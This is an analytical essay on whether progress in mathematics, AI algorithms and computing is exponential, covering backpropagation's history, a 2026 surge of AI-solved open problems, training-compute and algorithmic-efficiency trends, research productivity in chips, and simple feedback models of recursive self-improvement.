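Reverse-mode differentiation, which AI researchers call backpropagation, has the most complicated history. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the ideas behind it to the 1950s and finds its core idea in a principle of control theory from about 1960. According to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), the method itself most likely first appeared in 1970, when Seppo Linnainmaa used it to estimate rounding errors. AI researchers reinvented it several times before David Rumelhart and colleagues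 popularized it in 1986.

Schmidhuber seems right that backpropagation is more than the chain rule under another name, because it is an *efficient* way of applying the rule. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and run the network again. For a network with a billion weights that takes a second to run, a single training step would take about 32 years. Backpropagation starts from the error and reuses the slopes it has already found, like the −8 above, so it gets all billion rates in about the time of a few runs.

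The transformer raises a similar difficulty. Its central operation, attention, compares words by multiplying and adding numbers, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. A nineteenth-century mathematician could have followed all of this. Schmidhuber dates a simplified form of the transformer to his own 1991 work, though he acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest in writing a history that features his team so prominently.

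The mathematics of AI therefore looks older or newer depending on what counts as an idea. Nearly all the operations in the step are old, but the way language models combine them dates from 2017.

### Why old foundations prove little

Any subject that builds on itself has old foundations, however fast it grows. Suppose the stock of mathematical ideas had doubled every 20 years since 1676. By 2026, half of all ideas would be less than 20 years old and only about 0.2% would date from before 1850. A training step would still need the chain rule, just as it would if mathematics had stood still since 1970. The age of the foundations therefore cannot show whether mathematics kept growing exponentially or stopped.

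The spacing of the dates is also weak evidence of a trend. The gaps between entries in the table shrink from 87 years at the start to one year around 1970, then jump to 47. The early entries could suggest acceleration and the last one stagnation, but adding a single invention from the 1990s would change that pattern.

The argument is right that old ideas can remain impractical for a long time until computing becomes cheap enough. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, introduced a working method for training networks with many layers, and a 1971 paper described a network with eight. Shun-ichi Amari and a student trained a five-layer network by stochastic gradient descent in the late 1960s, when computing, by Schmidhuber's estimate, cost billions of times more than it does now. Such networks took decades to become widely useful, probably more because of that cost than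 because of missing mathematics.

Still, the revival of neural networks took more than faster machines. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to large labelled datasets and new algorithms along with better hardware. The estimate by Genewein and colleagues that algorithms become three times as efficient each year also suggests that hardware was not the only cause of progress. Some of that gain may come from better data or from old ideas newly adopted, but running the same methods on faster chips would have produced none of it.

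### From mathematics to patents

If new mathematics takes decades to find a use, today's technology will rest on older mathematics whatever mathematicians are doing now. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the delay in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). They linked 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles in one citation network and looked for the shortest path from each patent to an article. A patent that cites an article has a distance of 1. A patent that cites no article but cites a patent with a distance of 1 has a distance of 2, and so on (Clancy, *how useful is science*).

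Among articles cited at least once, 80% were linked through citations to a later patent, and 61% of patents were linked back to an article. Linked articles were typically two to four citations away from a patent, and linked patents were typically the same distance from an article. Computer science papers were on average little more than one citation from a patent, while mathematics papers were farther away. When a patent cited an article directly, the article was on average 6.7 years older than the patent application. For more distant articles, the average gap rose to about 20 years.

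These figures probably understate the delay for the oldest mathematics, because inventors rarely cite ideas that have become common knowledge. A patent on a training method wouldn't cite Leibniz for the chain rule, for example. Patent citations also serve mainly to define what an inventor can legally claim, and they leave out much of the science that inventors use. Long citation chains, on the other hand, can connect work that has little in common. If every document cited 20 others, four steps back could reach 160,000 documents. Still, distance in the citation network seems meaningful, because patents closer to science tended to be more valuable in a study that Clancy describes.

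A two-decade delay would make much of applied mathematics look dated even during a boom. Some applications are also unexpected. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on mathematician Terence Tao's blog, gives the example of knot theory, which turned out to describe how enzymes untangle DNA.

### The surge of 2026

Until recently, solutions to famous problems came slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. Notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. AI Impacts warned of various biases, but at that rate mathematicians would resolve about 0.7 of every 100 open conjectures a year.

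The pace of solving open mathematical problems rose abruptly in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when the top 100 were solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof in November with the company's internal Claude models.

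Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, close to the rate AI Impacts found. Thirty-two in six months is at least 70 times as fast. If that pace continued, half of the problems still open would be solved in under a year.

Ranking problems by mentions avoids having to judge their importance, but it may bias the comparison towards recent solutions, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to gather mentions than one that stayed open until 2026. The bias would have to be enormous to explain a seventyfold jump, though, and the AI Impacts list, compiled using a different method, shows much the same slow pace before the surge.

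Late record-keeping can also inflate such counts. A website tracks which of the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. This probably did not affect djbinder's count much, since a proof of one of the 100 most-discussed problems would hardly go unnoticed for years.

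A single release by OpenAI accounts for much of the wider surge. On 6 October 2026 the company published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. On average, each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

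The release covered 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance instead of mentions. Language models compare the problems two at a time, and a statistical model combines the results. The language models may judge mathematical importance in odd ways, but the surge appears in both rankings.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, even though a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim and computers are good at searching. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems. For human results over the past decade, the share was a quarter.

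New mathematics is now arriving faster, at least in the form of solutions to known problems, but the growth isn't exponential. The record is nearly flat for a long stretch and then jumps, and no constant doubling time fits both. The count must also level off however capable AI becomes, because a list of 100 problems can't yield more than 100 solutions.

### Solving problems and founding fields

A solution answers a question someone has already asked, and it usually relies on existing concepts. OpenAI's results draw heavily on earlier work. DePue's *Cited by AGI* counts 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors in the 722 manuscripts behind the release. Human mathematicians also cite their predecessors, so the references don't show that the AI results lack new ideas.

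The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his own ideas among the solutions from OpenAI's model. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the release, Sauer describes the idea as a trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used it to solve two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart", and he called both solutions deeply creative. Using an old trick where nobody had thought to try it seems to be a new idea itself, and much human mathematics advances the same way.

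A shortage of good questions could slow progress. Tao (2026) argued in September that fruitful open problems are like a non-renewable resource that is now being mined. Anyone can invent more problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach us nothing. If Tao is right, the number of worthwhile solutions will follow an S-curve unless people or machines also get better at finding questions. But Auffinger expects AI to lead mathematicians to new questions, and points out that biologists already have many that need new mathematics.

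Grading problems by significance only partly solves the difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems sorted into tiers based on mathematicians' opinions. The tiers separate major results from minor ones, but a benchmark of posed problems still cannot measure the creation of a new field that nobody thought to ask for.

The history of the training step suggests this is a serious omission. None of its main parts came from solving a famous open problem. Legendre wanted to calculate the orbits of comets, Shannon was studying how to send messages over noisy channels, and Linnainmaa was estimating rounding errors. A count of solved problems, such as djbinder's, would have missed all three. Such a count therefore cannot show whether AI is founding new fields, and six months is too short to conclude that it isn't.

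Practical benefits may also take time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, but the gain is far too small for anyone to deploy it soon. If none of the results has a practical use yet, none has helped to build better AI, so the release is not in itself evidence of self-driven growth. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find valuable uses for some of them. The delays Ahmadpoor and Jones measured suggest that those uses would arrive in the 2030s and 2040s, though they could come much sooner if AI also takes over understanding and applying the results.

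## How fast has computing grown, and what has driven it?

The evidence for long-run exponential growth is stronger in computing than in patents or mathematics. The cost of a calculation has fallen steeply since the 1940s, and the amount of computation used for the largest AI models has grown even faster. Calculations and dollars both have a natural zero, so their growth rates have a clear meaning. But the pace has depended on rising spending, by chip makers on research and by AI companies on each model.

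### Moore's law and the cost of a calculation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the most economical chip of 1975 would hold 65,000 components. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended a rate of roughly one doubling a year. He had little evidence for it, since the number of components had been doubling yearly for only about four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. The forecast was still nearly right, as the number doubled nine times in the next ten years. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. That rate, which equals continuous growth of 35% a year, held for about four decades. It multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million between 1971 and 2014.

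A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) instead measured what machines could do. His data cover 253 devices, and his unit of computing power is roughly the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they added and later ones by their performance on standard test programs. Linking different tests could have distorted the index, so he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

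Adjusted for inflation, computing power cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than computing by hand had. The fall did not follow a single exponential. Before 1945 the cost fell by less than 1% a year. The trend broke around 1944, and the cost fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. Nordhaus uses continuous rates, so at 37% the cost halved about every 22 months, and at 64% about every 13 months. The pace also varied over shorter periods. The cost fell by 22% a year between 1975 and 1985 and by 74% a year in the following decade.

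Kurzweil's chart of calculators and computers shows a smooth upward bend. Nordhaus's series looks more like a nearly flat line, a sharp kink during the Second World War and then a run of straight segments with different slopes. The kink came when vacuum tubes began to replace gears and relays, two decades before Moore's article, so rapid progress began before the integrated circuit.

The fall in the cost of computing has probably slowed since Nordhaus wrote. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost was still falling fast, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. But it was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips.

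### The growth of training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, in step with Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

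That pace did not last. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced ones) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over eight years, growth at that rate multiplies compute by about 400,000, while OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling multiplies it by about 300 million. Projecting OpenAI's trend from 2018 to 2026 would therefore give a figure about 800 times higher than the slower trend does.

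The newest part of the record is the least certain, because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend held, the largest run in November 2026 would be about eight times bigger. A run that size may well have taken place, but there are also signs of a lull. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

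### Mostly more money

A training run's compute equals the money spent on it times the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A run that lasts twice as long on the same machines costs about twice as much, so longer runs account for part of the rise in spending. The remaining factor, 3.5 / 1.4 = 2.5, comes from buying or renting more hardware at once. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total.

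| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware at once | 2.5 | about 55% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.49 | about 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | about 20% |
| All three multiplied | 5.2 | 100% |

About three-quarters of the growth in compute came from spending more and only a quarter from better chips, so Moore's law alone would have produced far less growth. This split is rough because the hardware figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, but only a large error would change the main result.

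Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Capital spending on AI across all companies was approaching $1 trillion a year when Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* came out. The leading laboratories have been able to expand their computing faster than the industry as a whole partly because other companies held most of the chips, which left the laboratories room to increase their share. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

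### Algorithmic progress

Better methods can stand in for more compute. The most cited estimate of this algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known formula for a language model's error:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is error that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra weights and text, and that this effect grows exponentially over time. They fitted the growth rate to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

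Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better methods improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to scaling and the rest to algorithms.

However, this is weak evidence that algorithmic progress has been exponential, because the formula assumes exponential growth. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace changed around each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong sign of a drastic speed-up, but they acknowledged that they could have missed a smaller one with their data. They also never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models.

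In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, these innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their individual gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other studies' estimates for untested innovations still left the total below 100.

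Gundlach and colleagues explain that a few innovations help large models much more than small ones. Before the transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, with the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

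This undermines the usual picture of algorithmic progress as a steady stream of inventions. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one grows with compute C as

f(C) = k · C^p

and that compute itself grows exponentially, as C₀ · e^(gt). The advantage is then proportional to e^(pgt), so it grows exponentially too, even if nobody invents anything after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers with one later addition would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, simply because companies train larger ones. Relative to plain transformers, the same models have a constant advantage of two, so their growth rate is zero. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate they assume, 63% corresponds to p ≈ 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the transformer's advantage by about 2.2.

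As Ho points out, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments to about 100,000 times as much compute. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Still, older designs do seem to fall further behind in large models. A guest article on Epoch AI's site, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, surveyed the literature and reached the related conclusion that the biggest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

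*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted the usual assumption that capability is C = A · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. It offers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. But it adds that researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because they expected compute to grow. If compute had stayed flat, they might have put more work into methods for small models, and found some. The experiments can't rule this out, since they cover only the innovations that people made.

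Other estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses what companies charge to run models, and finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It then restricts the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removes the fall in hardware prices, which leaves about threefold a year for algorithms. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and gets only 1.6-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests a much higher rate, based on how fast later models match earlier ones with less compute.

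| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods of 2012–2023 relative to the LSTM | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models of 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models, less hardware gains | 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess in 2026, all training methods and data | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
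| MIRI | Later models catching up with earlier ones | 60-fold |

Much of the gap between the lower and higher figures may come from data. In his 2026 article, Ho argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name because better training data may account for most of it. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's training compute, not the teacher's, which makes the saving look like the result of a better algorithm. Ho also reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill criticized Ho's 2024 estimate for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

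The compute needed to reach a given performance probably falls severalfold each year. But the evidence doesn't establish that the rate is constant, and some of the measured gain is growth in compute counted a second time.

### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. According to the 2017 version of the paper, they collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned chips. They then divided total spending by the earnings of college graduates to find how many researchers the money could have hired.

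Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Transistor density kept growing at 35% a year, so research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 18. That factor depends on which spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives 8 and the broadest gives 26.

Economists describe this with a research production equation:

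dA/dt = a · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress depends on research effort, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how the existing technology affects the next improvement. If φ is positive, better technology makes further progress easier, in absolute terms, and if φ is negative, progress gets harder because the easy ideas have already been found.

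Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = a · S^λ · A^(φ−1)

If φ = 1, then A drops out and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as the technology improves, and growth slows unless S rises to compensate. To hold g constant, S^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ). Writing g_S for the growth rate of research effort, this means

λ · g_S = (1 − φ) · g, or g = λ · g_S / (1 − φ).

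Steady exponential growth in the technology therefore needs exponential growth in effort. If φ is above 1, growth speeds up even if the number of staff stays constant.

For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues take λ = 1. With g = 0.35 and g_S = 0.068, 1 − φ is 0.068 / 0.35, or about 0.19, so φ is about 0.8. Each time transistor density doubled, the next doubling required about 14% more researchers to keep the same pace. Over the 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, that compounds to about an 18-fold increase (1.144^21.5 ≈ 18).

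The equation also gives an estimate of what would have happened if the industry had frozen its research effort in 1971. With S constant and an initial growth rate g₀, the solution is

A(t) / A(0) = [1 + (1 − φ) · g₀ · t]^(1/(1−φ)).

With φ = 0.8 and g₀ = 0.35, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of 3 millionfold. By then it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Progress would still have been impressive, but not exponential, and its curve on a logarithmic chart would have steadily flattened.

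Chips were the most favourable case that Bloom and colleagues found. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that 1 − φ is 3.4, which makes φ strongly negative. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because research effort grew so quickly, and effort grew because better chips were so valuable to so many industries. Productivity still falls if λ is 3/4 instead of 1, but by an estimated 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

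### Are ideas really harder to find?

A note in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series objects to the choice of baseline. It argues that chips had become tens of millions of times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again took some 25 times as many people as doubling the density of the original chip. In absolute terms, researchers became far more productive, and by Bloom and colleagues' figures each one added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They define an idea as an improvement by a constant *percentage*, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" However, percentages are the right measure for judging whether exponential growth can sustain itself.

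Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms that increased their patenting also became more productive, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined. The 2025 version also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. Asterisk's essay on the findings, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

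Much of the answer lies in how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. If firms file twice as many patents but each improves a product by half as much, patents per researcher rise while research productivity, in their sense, stays flat. Changes in patent law and business strategy can also raise the count. Fort and colleagues partly guard against this by linking patents to growth in labour productivity, so their results cast doubt on the claim that ideas have run short across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues themselves allow for other explanations, such as established firms doing more research just to defend their markets.

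The chip result is harder to dispute because it doesn't use patents to measure output. The industry paid for 18 times as much research and got the same percentage growth. The growth cost that much even if the firms wasted more of the money.

### Fast-growing inputs as a bad sign

Many people took OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute as a reason to expect very capable AI soon. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that the chart could just as easily suggest the opposite. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it must have contributed less to AI progress than they thought. The growth was also less likely to last, because faster growth reaches the limits of money and hardware sooner.

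Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people in other fields worry when inputs rise rapidly. In drug research, for example, spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same. He thought anyone who treats AI differently should explain why. The best reason he could find was that AI might need to pass some threshold, such as the computing power of the human brain, before it became broadly capable. Faster growth would then get it there sooner. But he thought it very hard to make a convincing case that such a threshold existed and that reaching it would be almost enough to make AI broadly capable.

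Garfinkel's reasoning about returns holds up well, and so does the warning that the pace was unsustainable, as the doubling time has since lengthened from 3.4 months to about five. But Garfinkel also expected that, barring major changes, progress would soon slow and leave people underwhelmed, which looks wrong. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) came out, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Rising inputs can show that progress is expensive, but they don't show how much the next improvement will be worth. Companies were willing to pay for several more years of rapid growth in compute, and the returns were large enough to matter even if each further gain cost more.

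### Machines that help to design chips

Computers have long helped improve computers, because engineers use software to design chips. Nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Bloom and colleagues' figures already include this help. Better design tools would raise measured research productivity, as would any useful idea from another field, but productivity still fell 18-fold.

AI has begun to help as well. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming AI chip. DeepMind gave no figure for the benefit to the chip. It did report that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and that faster code cut the training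 time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

A 0.7% gain is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but it is small compared with the trends. At 49% a year, AI chips improve by that much per dollar in about six days. Algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, cuts the compute needed for training by 1% in about three days. Gains of this size would noticeably change the growth rate only if AI produced them every week or so. But AlphaEvolve's results came from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how often AI produces such gains now.

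## Does growth in computing show that intelligence drives its own growth?

Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and engineers use each generation of chips to help design the next. Many people conclude that machine intelligence already drives its own growth, and that growth will speed up once machines take over the rest of the research. This conclusion holds only if feedback caused the exponential growth, more computing brings proportionally more intelligence, and more intelligent machines are proportionally better at improving machines.

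### One curve, two causes

Let I stand for the level of machine intelligence, or of computing power. Suppose that progress depends only on outside inputs, such as money and researchers, which grow at a steady rate g:

dI/dt = b · e^(gt)

I does not appear on the right-hand side, so there is no feedback. The solution still settles into exponential growth at the rate g. If b = g · I₀, where I₀ is the starting level, the curve is exactly I₀ · e^(gt).

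Now suppose that the inputs stay constant and progress depends only on the level already reached:

dI/dt = c · I^p

The exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. If p = 1, the solution is I₀ · e^(ct), which is the same kind of curve. For any other p, dividing both sides by I^p and integrating gives

I^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) · c · t

If p is below 1, I rises only as a power of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks as time passes. Because the exponent 1 − p is then negative, I becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at

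T = 1 / [(p − 1) · c · I₀^(p−1)] = 1 / [(p − 1) · g₀]

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. In the table, every curve starts at 1 and at first grows by 35% a year, the pace of transistor density under Moore's law.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 20 | 202 | 1,097 | 169,000 |
| 30 | 1,311 | 36,300 | infinite since year 28.6 |
| 40 | 6,340 | 1.2 million | – |

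Self-driven growth therefore stays exponential for decades only if p is almost exactly 1. Bacteria in a fresh dish grow this way because each one divides at about the same rate however many others there are, so doubling the colony doubles its growth. Research has no comparable mechanism to keep p at 1. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year for four decades. Steadily rising inputs would explain this, but feedback alone would explain it only if p happened to be almost exactly 1. If anything, such steady growth is evidence against feedback being the main cause.

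The steady rise in inputs also needs an explanation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute now called MIRI, suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's law. The underlying problems could then have become harder at an irregular rate while the curve stayed smooth. He offered this only as a possibility and knew of no easy way to check it.

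Yudkowsky described this ambiguity differently in a 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The record of Moore's law fits the hypothesis that computing grows exponentially with the number of times Mars orbits the Sun as well as it fits the hypothesis that computing grows exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking and building. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so the past record can't show which hypothesis is right. The two would predict different growth only if the researchers sped up.

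### Eighteen months, then nine

The classic runaway case imagines exactly that. Suppose the researchers are programs that run on the chips they design, and the first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in 9 months, and the 18 months after that in 4.5. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months

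Yudkowsky first posed the question in 1996, at the age of 17. That version, whose opening lines appear in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), used a doubling time of two years, so the series ends after four years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had earlier developed a model that Thorstad also classes as hyperbolic. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff expected self-improving machines to arrive between 1991 and 2045.

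The 36-month sum assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only when a doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small gain immediately, their speed s follows ds/dt = k · s², with k = ln 2 / 18 per month. This is the feedback equation with p = 2, and s reaches infinity after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26.

The later steps are absurd if taken literally. The eleventh doubling would take about 13 hours, and no chip factory could retool that fast. *Sustained Strong Recursion* says the scenario is unrealistic, since it assumes that factories, robots and sensors all speed up with the researchers. The scenario is meant to show how feedback changes the shape of a curve, and it allows for interruptions. If human engineers would have been stuck on a chip problem for ten years, researchers running 64 times as fast would still need ten years of their own time to solve it, but only about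 eight weeks would pass on the calendar.

Between 1971 and 2014, the computers that engineers used to design chips became enormously faster, yet the doubling time of transistor density stayed close to two years. If the speed of those computers had set the pace of research, each doubling would have taken half as long as the one before, and the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... years would have ended in 1975.

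Yudkowsky's explanation is that engineers who use computers are very different from engineers who run on them. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a thought experiment in which Intel's 2008 staff have only computers from 1998, or else sealed computers from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, and that the cost would still be a small part of its income. Neither of them had figures from Intel. In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that factors can reinforce each other in a loop without growth speeding up. The equation with p below 1 describes such a loop.

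Another possible reply is that the feedback was strong but harder problems hid it. Each generation of computers may have helped engineers much more than the last, while the next generation became harder to build by the same amount. Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on how hard each successive improvement is, which nobody can observe directly, and that faster engineers would make those improvements sooner. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept the same slope even after $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested off the cuff that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. A mind a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if its next chip still took 18 months.

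This seems a good objection to Kurzweil's forecast, but it also applies to the hidden-feedback reply. If strong feedback had existed since 1971, rising difficulty would have had to cancel it almost exactly for more than forty years.

### Machines in place of researchers

The research production equation, dA/dt = a · S^λ · A^φ, makes the question more precise. Here A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. The exponent φ is the net effect of better technology helping researchers and the problems getting harder. For chips φ was about 0.8, but that value could come from two strong effects or two weak ones.

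Now let machines do the research. If the amount of research they do is proportional to the level of the technology, then S = m · A for some constant m, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = a · m^λ · A^(λ+φ)

This is the feedback equation again, with p = λ + φ. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

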